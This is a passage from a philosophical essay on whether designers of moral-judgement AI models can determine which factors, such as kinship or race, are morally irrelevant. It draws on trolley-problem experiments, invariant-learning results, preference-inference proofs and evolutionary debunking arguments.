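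Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, suspected that many of these people were instead answering whether the act was right overall. He reran two of the experiments with Andow's wording and with a longer version, in which participants first said what the agent should do and then read an explanation that the next question concerned only one aspect of the act. In the first experiment, 90 per cent agreed with the explanation and 70 per cent without it. In the second, the figures were 87 and 66 per cent. Inconsistent answers were less than half as common with the explanation. It also removed an order effect. With Andow's wording, 91 per cent agreed that saving five people counts in favour of diverting the trolley if they saw that case first, but only 62 per cent did if they saw the pushing case first.

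This is good evidence that people can separate a relevance judgement from a verdict when somebody explains the difference, but weaker evidence that they agree about relevance. Dabbagh tested only whether deaths and lives saved count, which hardly any moral theory denies. An invariance constraint instead requires the judgement that a factor never counts in the cases the model will meet, and someone can easily accept that before thinking of a counterexample.

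### What influences them anyway

Uhlmann and colleagues found that most students call race irrelevant, then tested whether it affected verdicts. In the first experiment, 88 students read about throwing a man in front of a trolley to save 100 people. Half read about sacrificing Tyrone Payton to save members of the New York Philharmonic, and the rest about sacrificing Chip Ellsworth III to save members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. Liberal students were more willing to justify sacrificing Chip than Tyrone, while more conservative students showed no reliable difference.

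The people being saved also differed in the first experiment, so the second, with 176 participants, changed only the name of an injured man thrown off an overcrowded lifeboat. The pattern was the same. The researchers asked the non-students in this sample whether they would have answered differently if the man had been of another race, and 92 per cent said no.

A third experiment found conservatives more accepting of civilian deaths in a military attack when the civilians were Iraqi than when they were American. But the attackers changed too, from American troops to Iraqi insurgents, and few people think it is irrelevant who is attacking whom. The results about race also need caution, because the samples were small, several key results only just reached statistical significance, and the name "Ellsworth III" suggests money as well as race.

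Such data are also hard to turn into a constraint because each participant saw only one version, so a gap between the groups doesn't reveal who was inconsistent. But a designer can put a lower limit on the share of judges who were. Suppose that judges answer yes or no, that she assigns the versions at random, and that approval differs by g between the groups. If a share q of the judges say openly that the factor should count, they can account for at most q of that gap. So at least g − q of all the judges must be responding to a factor they disown.

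In the promise case, approval was 30 points higher for the brother. If only 13 per cent of the judges thought that kinship should count, at least 17 per cent would be letting it affect their approval while thinking that it should not. If 54 per cent thought that it should count, they could account for the whole gap.

### Cases judged side by side

A more direct way to find out whether people endorse an influence on their judgements is to show it to them. In a 2005 study, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov found that people who saw only one appeal were willing to give more for a single identified child than for a group of children, but people who had to choose between the two favoured the group. Netta Barak-Corren and colleagues reported in 2018 that considering two trolley dilemmas together made people's moral judgements more consistent.

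The influences that vanish in such comparisons may not always be irrelevant. In *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, Bartels (2008) asked participants to evaluate policies that knowingly harm a resource to prevent a greater harm, and policies that merely allow the greater harm. When participants evaluated both options together, the total amount of harm influenced their approval, but the difference between doing harm and allowing it did not. Perhaps they realized that this distinction, which many moral theories accept, doesn't matter, or perhaps a comparison draws attention to whatever is easiest to compare, which is usually an amount. A designer who treated every vanishing influence as irrelevant would push her model towards consequentialism without having asked the judges about it.

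Uhlmann and colleagues also gave 38 students both versions of the trolley story, one after the other. All of them wrote that race should not be a factor, and their two sets of answers were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. But the answers depended on which story came first. On a scale where zero is the sample average, liberals who began with Tyrone scored −0.45 for him and −0.51 for Chip, while those who began with Chip scored 0.19 for both. They had matched their second answer to a first answer that still depended on the name.

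### A procedure

These findings suggest that a designer should ask the judges about a conflict directly rather than wait for it to disappear.

1. Ask each judge which kinds of factor should count in which settings, with an explanation like Dabbagh's.
2. Give her paired cases that differ in one factor, far enough apart that she doesn't copy her earlier answer.
3. If her verdicts differ because of a factor she has called irrelevant, show her both verdicts and her relevance judgement, and ask which of the three she wants to change.
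4. Apply the constraint only where she still disowns the factor, and use her revised verdicts as the labels.

Suppose 100 judges go through this in the promise case. At first, 40 approve whoever the passenger is, 30 disapprove whoever he is, and 30 approve only for the brother, so approval is 70 per cent for the brother and 40 per cent for the stranger, as before. Among the last 30, the designer shows the conflict to those who called kinship irrelevant and checks that the others meant what they said. Of these 30, 18 hold that being his brother is a good reason. The other 12 say it should not have influenced them, and 9 of them now approve in both cases and 3 in neither. Approval is then 67 per cent for the brother and 49 per cent for the stranger. The gap has fallen from 30 points to 18, and those 18 points reflect the judges' considered opinion.

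This has an advantage over simply requiring equal verdicts, because the judges decide what the shared verdict is, whereas otherwise it would depend on the mix of cases in the data. The procedure can also find a factor either relevant or irrelevant, since all 30 judges might have stood by kinship, or none. It therefore meets the first condition for discovering irrelevance instead of imposing it.

Some apparent conflicts will be noise. Kyle Boerstler and colleagues asked people the same questions about which patient should get a kidney in ten sessions over two weeks, and reported in 2024 that answers to the controversial ones changed roughly 10 to 18 per cent of the time. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) treats the stability of kidney preferences as something to model in its own right. A designer should therefore repeat some cases unchanged. Random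 wavering would lead about as many judges to approve only for the stranger as only for the brother, while an influence of kinship would make those numbers unequal. Boerstler and colleagues measured verdicts about patients, though, and a judge's opinion on whether drinking should count at all might be more or less stable than her choice between two drinkers.

### Why the general judgement should win

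In *Experimental ethics, intuitions, and morally irrelevant factors*, Peter Königs poses a dilemma for anyone who uses a general judgement about which factors are morally relevant to overturn a verdict about a particular case. If general judgements always outrank case verdicts, the argument is "dialectically useless", as the lecture slides *Quick Objections to Greene’s Argument* quote him, because a person who ranks them that way was never relying on the verdicts. If case verdicts are good evidence, a strong one may show that the factor does matter, and then we should reject the relevance judgement instead.

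A designer can avoid the first half of this more easily than Greene, who was attacking a theory. But even if relevance judgements always overrode verdicts, the designer would still need verdicts to learn what to do once race is excluded. Knowing that race is irrelevant doesn't settle whether to throw an injured man off a lifeboat.

The second half does apply to Frances Kamm, whom Königs associates with giving case verdicts priority. In her books, she builds principles out of long series of carefully varied cases. Someone who works this way will often resolve a conflict by taking back the general claim. A judge might tick "should not count" for social distance while thinking of neighbours and colleagues, then meet the case of the two rocks and realise that she had forgotten about her brother. She has learned something from the verdict, and a constraint based on her first answer would erase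 it. Yet even Kamm, as Königs notes, accepts that a principle must do more than fit the cases. It must also express some plausible value, considered on its own.

Königs also cites Michael Huemer's proposal that we should keep whichever judgement seems more obvious, however general or specific it is. This seems the best policy for the procedure, and the third step already allows it, since the judge may change any of her three answers. *Intuitions, Experiments, and Armchairs* (2014) supports at least not ranking general judgements first automatically. It rejects three arguments for giving case intuitions no weight, based on disagreement, framing effects and debunking explanations. A weakness of Huemer's policy is that the verdict a judge is surest of may be the one that comes from her prejudice.

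### Economists and ancillary conditions

Economists have worked through a similar problem. They usually infer what is good for people from what people choose, but choices also vary with things that seem irrelevant to their good. An employee may save 10 per cent of her salary if her pension plan's default is 10 per cent, and 3 per cent if the default is 3 per cent.

In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed describing a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options, and d is an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that may affect what people choose but that a planner should not treat as relevant in evaluating the options. Defaults and the order of a menu are typical examples. If C(X, d) is the set of options that a person is willing to choose in that situation, then x is unambiguously better for her than y when

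y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in which both x and y are available.

Option x is unambiguously better than y for her if she never chooses y when she could have x, whatever the ancillary condition. The employee sometimes picks 10 per cent over 3 and sometimes the reverse, so neither is unambiguously better for her. An economist can rank them only by discarding some of her choices, for instance by showing that she misread the form. Discarding more choices lets the economist rank more options.

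In moral terms, if kinship is treated as an ancillary condition, a judge who approves of breaking the promise only for the brother has no unambiguous view about breaking it. This is a more modest result than an average of her two verdicts. But the framework doesn't identify the ancillary conditions. Their definition already contains the word "relevant", and an economist has to assign the default to d and the size of the pension to X. In the moral case, someone would likewise have to decide whether kinship is relevant, which is the decision at issue.

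Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this kind of welfare economics in 2016. They argued that its practitioners picture a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences inside a faulty psychological shell, and hope to recover those preferences by correcting for the shell's mistakes. But such preferences may not exist. Someone could reason flawlessly and still want the cake more when it is at the front of the counter, because wanting something isn't a conclusion reached by reasoning. Bernheim and Rangel have a partial defence, since they work from choices and don't assume that true preferences lie behind those choices. The criticism is more damaging to an economist who discards choices as mistakes and claims to know what the person really wanted.

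It also counts against the strongest reading of the procedure for moral judges. The liberal students who read about both men had firm views on race. If they had also had a settled, race-blind view about the trolley, they should have reached it whichever man came first. Instead, they seem to have formed their view of the trolley case on the spot. The designer can still use a judge's revised verdict because the judge now endorses it, but she shouldn't claim it shows what the judge thought all along. She should also vary the order in which she presents the two sides of a conflict to see whether the revision depends on it.

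### Whose reflection, and on what

In *Some Socratic Modesty*, Sackris and Dale (2024) doubt that judges or researchers know which factors moral judgements should respond to. They cite an experiment by Ezio Di Nucci in which people first considered a trolley that they could also divert onto themselves. When they then faced the ordinary switch case, more than 60 per cent were unwilling to divert the trolley onto a stranger, although most people usually approve of doing so. Sackris and Dale suggest that the participants had noticed a relevant factor they usually overlook, namely whether they would accept the sacrifice they would be imposing.

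If so, the factors that judges list as relevant depend on which cases they have seen, and the designer still influences the list by choosing the questions. She can reduce that influence by letting judges name factors themselves, as Freedman and colleagues did. But the doubt about moral knowledge doesn't support a list she writes herself, because it applies to her as much as to the judges.

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that handing moral questions to a group only moves the moral decisions elsewhere. Someone still has to decide who has standing in the group, how to elicit its members' judgements and, most importantly, how to combine them.

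The 100 judges show how much depends on the last of these. Suppose the 70 who gave matching verdicts from the start also say that kinship should not count. After reflection, 82 judges call kinship irrelevant, 67 approve when the passenger is the brother, and 51 disapprove when he is a stranger. These three majority views are inconsistent with one another, although no single judge's views are. If the designer lets the majority decide on relevance, she must overrule the majority about either the brother or the stranger. If she follows the verdicts, the model favours brothers although 82 judges reject that. She cannot learn which vote to follow from anything the judges could say about the promise itself.

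She could decline to pick one answer. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) describes a method that learns a range of preferences from people's answers and draws from it each time the algorithm assigns kidneys, so that minority views sometimes prevail. In the promise case, a model built this way would count kinship about 18 per cent of the time, but two people in identical situations could get different verdicts.

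The choice of judges matters even when the judges agree. Most of the students Uhlmann and colleagues asked were willing to count a victim's age, but a panel of seventy-year-olds might not be. If everyone on a panel believed that race should count, their relevance judgements would not conflict with their verdicts, so the procedure would not reduce the influence of race. A designer who refused to train a model on that panel would be acting on her own judgement of what is relevant.

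## Whether data or paired cases can show that a factor is irrelevant

A designer who trusts neither her own list nor the judges' opinions about relevance might hope to identify the irrelevant factors from the verdicts themselves. Researchers in invariant learning, a branch of machine learning, try something similar for spurious correlations. They assume that a dependable feature predicts the label in the same way wherever the data comes from, while a spurious one predicts it well under some conditions and badly under others. They call the data gathered under one set of conditions, such as in one country or one year, an environment.

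### Two accounts of the same labels

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that this cannot work without further assumptions when nobody has recorded which environment each data point came from. Their example has two yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no label. In a moral version, a website publishes stories about broken promises, each with one judge's verdict. The first feature is whether the need was urgent, and the second is whether the person in need was a relative. A feature matches the label if it is present and the judge approved, or if it is absent and the judge disapproved.

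| Which features match the verdict | Share of stories |
|---|---|
| Urgency and kinship | 63.75% |
| Only urgency | 11.25% |
| Only kinship | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

On one account of these figures, the judges respond only to urgency, and their verdicts match it 75 per cent of the time. Kinship matters only to the website's editors, who choose stories after seeing the verdicts and prefer approved stories about relatives and disapproved stories about strangers, so kinship matches the verdict in 80 per cent of the first year's stories and 90 per cent of the second year's, or 85 per cent overall. Because the editors ignore urgency, we can multiply the two rates. Both features match the verdict in 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 of the stories, only urgency in 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125, only kinship in 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125, and neither in 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375.

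On the opposite account, the judges respond only to kinship, which their verdicts match 85 per cent of the time, and the editors select for urgency. Urgency matches the verdict in 80 per cent of the first year's stories and 70 per cent of the second year's, an average of 75 per cent. Multiplying these rates gives the same four shares as before. With a million more stories, the designer could estimate those shares more precisely, but she still could not tell which account was true.

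She could tell if she knew which year each story came from. On the first account, urgency matches the verdict 75 per cent of the time in both years while the figure for kinship changes. On the second, kinship stays at 85 per cent while the figure for urgency changes.

Lin and colleagues generalise the example. Whenever a spurious feature is correlated with the label, we can construct another process that would generate exactly the same data, but in which something spurious is dependable.

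They also tested the result on pictures of handwritten digits coloured red or green. In one dataset, the label depends on the digit's shape and colour is spurious. In the other, the roles are reversed. The training figures are the same as in the two accounts above, with shape replacing urgency and colour replacing kinship. The spurious feature matches the label in only 10 per cent of the test pictures, so a model that relies on it does badly.

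| Training method | Accuracy when shape is dependable | Accuracy when colour is dependable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which infers the environments | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, which receives the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Training on the dependable feature alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) first trains an ordinary model and uses it to divide the data into environments. This works if that model relied on the spurious feature. Colour is the better predictor in both datasets, so the ordinary model relies mostly on colour, and EIIL learns to discard it even when the label depends on it. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) receives the environments and does well on both datasets. A method like EIIL, applied to moral labels, could treat whatever best predicts the judges' verdicts as a bias, and the best predictor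 might be how much harm an act does.

### What more environments can add

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, proved a similar impossibility for data in the form of networks, such as molecules. They avoid it by assuming that the spurious feature is either the better predictor in every environment or the worse one in every environment, and say that this resolves the example from Lin and colleagues. But both accounts of the website satisfy that assumption, because kinship is the better predictor in both years. So the designer also needs to know whether the better predictor is the spurious one. Chen and colleagues' method gets this information from an assistant model, which must pick up the spurious feature.

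Recording the environments solves the problem only if they differ in the right way. In simulations with two features, *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives examples where two different sets of features look stable across two environments, but only one still looks stable after a third environment is added. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) also shows that varied environments can sometimes reveal which features are stable when uniform ones can't.

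Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, found that a few very different environments can be more informative than many similar ones. If the spurious features behave the same way in every environment, even unlimited data may not help. In one setting they analyse, halving the difference between environments quadruples the number of examples needed. They also construct cases where an exhaustive search would find the stable feature but, if an unproved assumption about computational difficulty holds, no fast algorithm can.

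Lin and colleagues suggest inferring the environments from recorded information such as the time or place of each example. The designer must choose information that doesn't help predict the label once the dependable features are known. To check this, she needs some idea of what causes the labels. For example, she couldn't use the judge's country if people in different countries give different verdicts on the same story.

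### A perfect method would keep kinship

All this work counts a method as successful if it finds the features that cause the label. According to Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, when the environments vary enough, the stable sets of features are exactly those that contain every direct cause of the label and none of its effects. A stable set can also include harmless extras, such as the day of the week, so Patel identifies the direct causes as the smallest stable set.

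In the promise case, approval falls by 30 points when only the passenger changes, so kinship is a direct cause of the label and every stable set contains it. A perfect method would remove the influence of the website's editors but keep that of the judges' partiality, whether that partiality is a moral insight or a prejudice.

This is still useful to the designer. She may never have thought about the editors, and the method could remove their influence without anyone naming it. In that limited sense, data can show that a feature is irrelevant to what the judges are doing, but even this is hard to establish in practice. In Patel's simulations, two natural designs for the statistical test rejected stable sets 49.3 and 100 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent.

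Patel's result assumes that no environment changes how the label is produced. The website's two years satisfy this, because the judges stayed the same and only the selection of stories changed. A designer who wants to remove kinship could break the assumption by comparing groups of judges who think differently, but the outcome would then depend on which groups she compared. The invented figures below show how far approval moves when the passenger is a brother instead of a stranger, and when the broken promise harms the colleague seriously instead of slightly.

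| Environments compared | Effect of kinship | Effect of harm to the colleague | Effects that stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two countries | 30 and 5 points | 30 and 30 points | Harm only |
| Two decades in one country | 30 and 30 points | 30 and 30 points | Both |
| Calm and hurried judges | 30 and 30 points | 30 and 10 points | Kinship only |

Comparing countries gives her grounds for removing kinship, but comparing decades doesn't. If she compares calm judges with hurried ones, she would keep kinship and remove the harm to the colleague, which almost any moral theory counts as relevant. Strictly, there may be no stable set in the first and third rows. Removing kinship leaves a stable relation between harm and approval only if approval averaged over brothers and strangers happens to be the same in both countries.

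If she demanded that an effect be stable across every country, period and mood, she would keep any prejudice that everyone has always shared and lose any moral insight that spread late. Disapproval of slavery, for example, would fail a test that covered enough centuries. To choose environments whose stable effects are the morally relevant ones, she needs some view about which groups of judges see moral matters clearly and which changes of opinion were improvements.

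### Separating values from biases

Even if the designer knows every cause of a verdict, she has to decide which causes express what the judge values and which distort it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot settle this. They describe a person by a reward function R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and all of her biases. If π is the behaviour we observe, a pair (p, R) fits when

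p(R) = π.

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit. The proof takes one line: let p be the planner that produces π whatever the values are. For example, a judge who approves only when the passenger is a brother could be any of these people:

- She cares more about brothers and judges accordingly.
- She cares equally about brothers and strangers, but an emotional pull distorts her verdicts.
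- She cares more about strangers and always gives the opposite of the verdict that her values support.

Preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule out the third description, absurd as it is. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. We can turn a program for the first judge into one for the third by reversing the sign of her values and having the planner reverse it back, which adds very little code. Some of the simplest pairs are also useless. One describes a person who values nothing and merely behaves as she does, and another describes a person who values whatever she does at each moment and so never makes a mistake. A description that separates her values from hundreds of biases, each of a particular strength, would be much longer.

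They conclude that anyone who infers values from behaviour needs "normative assumptions", which observation cannot supply. They compare this to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. Asking people about their own biases doesn't avoid the problem, they argue, because the answers can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. Opinions about other people vary too, and they cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

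Such an assumption need not be a moral theory. Kantians and utilitarians can both accept that people usually act in ways that serve their aims, and this assumption rules out the third judge. But it doesn't help the designer choose between the first two descriptions, which are both reasonable, and she has to make that choice about kinship.

### An attempt to learn the biases

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a designer could instead learn the planner from data. They simulated agents moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some over- or underestimated the risk of slipping off course. A neural network learned how each agent turned rewards into moves, then used this to infer the rewards. They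 scored the inferred rewards by how much of the maximum reward someone could collect by planning perfectly with them.

| What the method assumes or receives | Average score |
|---|---|
| The agent plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| The agent is rational apart from random errors | 79.7% |
| The true rewards for some of the grids | 89.5% |
| The agent is close to perfect, as a starting point for learning | 86.4% |
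| Neither the true rewards nor that starting point | 2.6% |

Learning a bias was better on average than assuming the wrong one. But without known rewards or a starting assumption, the method learned almost nothing about what the agents wanted, though it still predicted their behaviour well. For the unbiased agent, it predicted 72.4 per cent of moves on new grids, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that started from near-perfect planning. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this difficulty, in which a model predicts behaviour well but is wrong about the values behind it.

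Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed, partly because the neural network planned only approximately. When they replaced it with an exact model of the unbiased agent, the score for that agent rose from about 87 to 98.1 per cent. They had no human data, and they assumed that an agent has the same bias in similar tasks, which they acknowledged is a strong assumption about people.

A designer could adapt the version with known rewards. She would start with cases where the right verdict is undisputed, such as a judge sentencing his own brother, and measure how far people's verdicts depart from the right one. She would then correct for the same departure in the promise case. But partiality that is a bias in a courtroom may be a proper concern for family at home, so she would have to decide whether the two cases are similar enough to use the same correction.

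Later work has found that irrationality can help an observer infer someone's values, but also creates further obstacles. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person always steers away from a hole, whatever she values, whereas an optimist risks falling in to reach the larger of two rewards. An observer learns more about values from the optimist, but has to know that she is optimistic rather than indifferent to the hole. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied agents whose preferences between the same two rewards can reverse as the rewards get closer in time, a common model of human impatience. They showed that such an agent's behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about its values to identify what would be best for it.

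### Cases that differ in only one respect

Philosophers have long tried to isolate a factor by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. In 1975 James Rachels described two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones goes in meaning to do the same, but his cousin slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Rachels thought Jones behaved just as badly as Smith, and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself.

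With this bare-difference method, Rachels asks the reader what is right, rather than just recording what people say, as counting labels does. If his verdict is correct, a designer could use the pair as evidence that the model should ignore the distinction. But the pair would have to be informative about other cases, such as a doctor who withdraws treatment and one who gives a lethal injection.

Shelly Kagan attacked that step in *The additive fallacy* (1988), which calls arguments of this kind contrast arguments. They treat the moral status of an act as a sum to which each factor makes its own contribution, so if killing adds nothing in the bathroom, it should add nothing anywhere. But factors can combine in other ways. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives the example of a football team of mediocre players who beat a team of brilliant individuals because they work well together, so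 no player's contribution can be measured without knowing who else is on the team.

A simple moral formula has the same feature. Suppose that

wrongness = harm × (1 − consent),

where harm runs from 0 to 10 and consent from 0, for none, to 1, for full consent.

| | No consent | Full consent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm of 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A designer who varied consent only in harmless cases, such as walking across someone's empty field, would conclude that consent makes no moral difference. If she then trained the model to ignore consent everywhere, it would have to treat an operation a patient had agreed to like the same cut made against his will. The example is too simple, since many people think crossing the field without permission is at least slightly wrong, but it shows how a true result about one pair of cases can mislead a designer about others.

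Averaging over many pairs helps only if the dangerous combinations are common. If 95 per cent of the designer's pairs involve no harm and 5 per cent involve a harm of 10, the average effect of consent is 0.5 on a scale of 10. She could easily dismiss that as noise, even though consent has the largest possible effect in the harmful pairs.

A pair of cases in which the factor makes a difference shows that it matters in at least one setting. This is more informative than a pair in which it makes no difference, since the factor could still matter in other settings. Labels can also hide a difference in cases like Rachels's. If 99 per cent of judges condemn both Smith and Jones, the labels cannot show whether they think one is worse, because nearly everyone has already given the harshest answer available.

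### Holism about reasons

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends a more general view, called holism, that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and count for nothing, or even against it, in another. The pleasure an act would give someone is usually a reason to do it, but it doesn't seem to be one when the person is a sadist watching his victim.

Evaluations of outcomes can work similarly. Dancy's *Essentially Comparative Concepts* discusses Derek Parfit's case in which extra people are added to a population without affecting anyone already in it. The extra people's lives are worth living but less good than the others'. Parfit calls the resulting inequality a bad feature but denies that it makes the outcome worse. A designer who tested inequality only in such cases might conclude that it never matters, even if the same inequality would make the outcome worse when it came from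 taking something from the poor.

Holism is compatible with moral principles. The formula for consent is a general principle, even though consent makes no difference in some cases and settles others. A defender of principles can say that we only need to describe the relevant factors and their combinations in enough detail, but Dancy doubts that such a description can ever be complete. On either view, the designer has to know the other circumstances before she can call a factor irrelevant.

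### Personal force and distance

People's judgements in Greene's 2009 trolley experiments show such a combination. Personal force, such as pushing, lowered approval mainly when the agent used the victim's death as a means to save the others, and made little difference when the death was a side effect. The study's title calls this an interaction between personal force and intention.

An experimenter who varied force only in side-effect cases would have found almost no effect. People who accept Greene's premise that force doesn't matter in itself might still think it matters when someone uses it to exploit a death, or that intention matters. Königs notes in *Experimental ethics, intuitions, and morally irrelevant factors* that the moral relevance of intention is less clear than that of force. So Greene's premise doesn't automatically apply to the combination of force and intention that drives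 the verdicts.

Paired cases can also make a factor seem more important than it is. In five experiments reported in *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation*, Nagel and Waldmann found that the apparent effect of distance in cases like the drowning child came from other things that vary with distance, such as how effective the help would be.

For example, suppose that, however far away the victim is, 90 per cent of judges say a person must help when help is certain to work, and 60 per cent say so when it may fail. If every nearby case in the data involves certain help and every distant case involves doubtful help, distance appears to lower agreement by 30 percentage points. If the designer also collects nearby cases with doubtful help and distant cases with certain help, the apparent effect of distance disappears.

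This comes close to showing that distance is irrelevant, but only to how people judge. If distance by itself has no influence on their judgments, the designer does not need a constraint to remove it. She still has to decide whether the model should ignore the factors that do influence people, such as shared group membership.

A null result may also miss an effect that depends on a combination of factors. In a second paper, *Spatial distance, availability of means, and moral obligation judgments*, Nagel and Waldmann (2013) found that people can feel a stronger obligation to help when their means of helping are close to the victim. For instance, someone in Berlin might own a boat moored beside a drowning man in Hamburg. A designer who recorded only the distance between the two people would miss this effect.

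### Ignoring a factor only in some circumstances

If a factor matters only in some circumstances, the designer can require the model to ignore it only where she thinks it is irrelevant, as with the rule that made a model ignore kinship only in impartial roles. Let C be the set of circumstances in which the model must ignore the factor. In the consent formula, C would contain only the cases with no harm, so the model could still tell the operation from the attack.

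The designer needs more moral information to specify C than to specify a blanket rule. If ten other yes-or-no features might affect whether consent matters, she has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations to consider. She can reduce the number by assuming that most features do not interact, but this is close to the assumption that Kagan criticised. She could also ask the judges which factors should count in each kind of situation, but few people would answer 1,024 questions about consent, and if she asked only some of them, she would have to guess the other answers.

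The designer could use experiments to decide which cases to ask about. For personal force, the relevant cases are those in which the agent uses the death as a means. If C contains only side-effect cases, the constraint hardly changes the model, because judges barely respond to force there. If C also contains the means cases, the constraint removes a large difference between the model's judgments of pushing a man and dropping him through a trapdoor. To include those cases, the designer needs a reason to think that judges who treat the two acts differently are mistaken.

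## Whether the causes of a judgement give an independent test

One possible reason to ignore a factor is where the judges' verdicts came from. If you learn that you believe something about Napoleon only because someone slipped you a pill that causes the belief, you should stop relying on it, and you don't need to know any history to see why. The philosopher Richard Joyce uses a pill like this to argue that evolution has left us in much the same position about morality. If this reasoning worked for a single factor, such as kinship, a designer could find out that the factor is irrelevant without already holding a moral view.

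### Debunking every moral belief, or only some

Kumar and May give debunking arguments this general form, lightly paraphrased:

1. People hold a certain class of moral beliefs mainly because of some process.
2. That process is defective, for instance because it is a poor guide to right and wrong.
3. So those beliefs are unjustified.

The conclusion concerns only whether the belief is justified. A belief caused by a pill may happen to be true, so the right response is to withhold judgement rather than believe the opposite.

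Global debunking arguments apply this form to all moral beliefs. Darwin speculated that if humans had evolved under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection shaped our values because of their effects on survival and reproduction, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if they matched moral truths that are independent of what anyone values. Because Street thinks we know some moral truths, she concludes that they depend on us. Joyce concludes instead that we have no grounds for our moral beliefs.

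Neither conclusion helps a designer choose what to exclude. If evolution discredits the judges' concern for the driver's brother, it equally discredits their concern for a patient in urgent need, leaving the designer with no labels worth learning from. The designer needs an argument that discredits some moral beliefs but not others.

### Does evolution explain away partiality?

Concern for relatives is the obvious test case. A full brother shares on average half of a person's genes, and a first cousin an eighth. When asked whether he would die for his brother, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane said no, but that he would for two brothers or eight cousins, who together would carry on average as many copies of his genes as he did.

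De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, use evolution to settle a conflict that had driven Sidgwick to despair. Sidgwick found two principles equally rational. One was egoism, on which each person has most reason to do what is best for herself. The other was universal benevolence, on which each person must give everyone's good equal weight. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

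1. An intuition is unreliable if we can plausibly explain it by evolution, or by some other process that doesn't track the truth.
2. Evolution can explain egoism and partiality towards relatives.
3. Evolution cannot explain belief in universal benevolence, because people who act on it help strangers to survive at the expense of their own genes.
4. A better explanation of that belief is reason, which evolved because it solved practical problems but also enables people to recognise truths of no use for survival.
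5. So universal benevolence remains justified, while its rivals do not.

In the choice between the two rocks, the judges treated a brother as worth w strangers. Suppose their verdicts imply that w is 3, and that the first two steps are right. The designer then loses her reason to think that w is 3 without gaining a reason to think that it is 1, the value an invariance constraint requires. That value comes from universal benevolence, and anyone who accepts that principle has already accepted that kinship gives a person's good no extra weight. So the evolutionary steps remove some evidence against a principle that de Lazari-Radek and Singer think we know through reason, but they don't show that kinship is irrelevant.

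The second step is also weaker for egoism than for kinship. As Haldane's arithmetic suggests, selection favours some sacrifice for relatives, which a strict egoist would refuse unless it also benefited her. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) concede this to the philosopher Roger Crisp. They still think evolution explains egoism more easily than it explains universal benevolence, because looking after oneself, unlike helping strangers, usually helps one's genes. They call their argument "persuasive but not decisive".

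The philosopher Brad Hooker tested the claim about relatives with an example that Singer and de Lazari-Radek quote. Most people think one should give a large benefit to an old, infertile relative rather than a small benefit to a young, fertile one, although the small benefit would do more to spread one's genes. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that universal benevolence implies the same verdict. If Hooker added that the old relative should also come before a stranger who would benefit even more, they could explain that judgement by saying that we learn morality from our parents and elders, who gain from such a rule.

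That may be true, but it shows how easily someone can find an unflattering origin for a belief she already doubts. Belief in universal benevolence could have an unflattering origin too. People who grow up in large societies hear from teachers and priests that everyone matters equally, and such societies may run more smoothly when people believe it. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, remarks that people's opinions about which moral views evolution can explain tend to match the moral views they already held.

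### Kahane's dilemma about pain

Kahane accepts the claims about what evolution explains but argues that they defeat the case for impartiality. Universal benevolence requires us to give everyone's good equal weight, but it doesn't specify what is good for anyone. Utilitarians like Singer add that suffering is bad. Evolution can explain this belief as easily as almost any other, since an animal that enjoyed being injured would leave few descendants. By the first step of the argument, the belief is therefore unreliable too.

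Few evolutionary explanations threaten the view that a good life consists of ascetic contemplation or celibate communion with God. A designer who removed every evolved concern from her model might therefore have to promote contemplation and ignore pain. She also can't treat pain as a separate problem. Kahane points out that a tendency to favour one's relatives would have had little evolutionary use without some idea of what is good for them. Selection must have favoured the two together, so an evolutionary explanation of partiality also explains the belief that pain is bad.

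He considers several ways to rescue the belief about pain, and finds that each rescues partiality as well.

| Defence of the belief that pain is bad | How a defender of partiality can use it |
|---|---|
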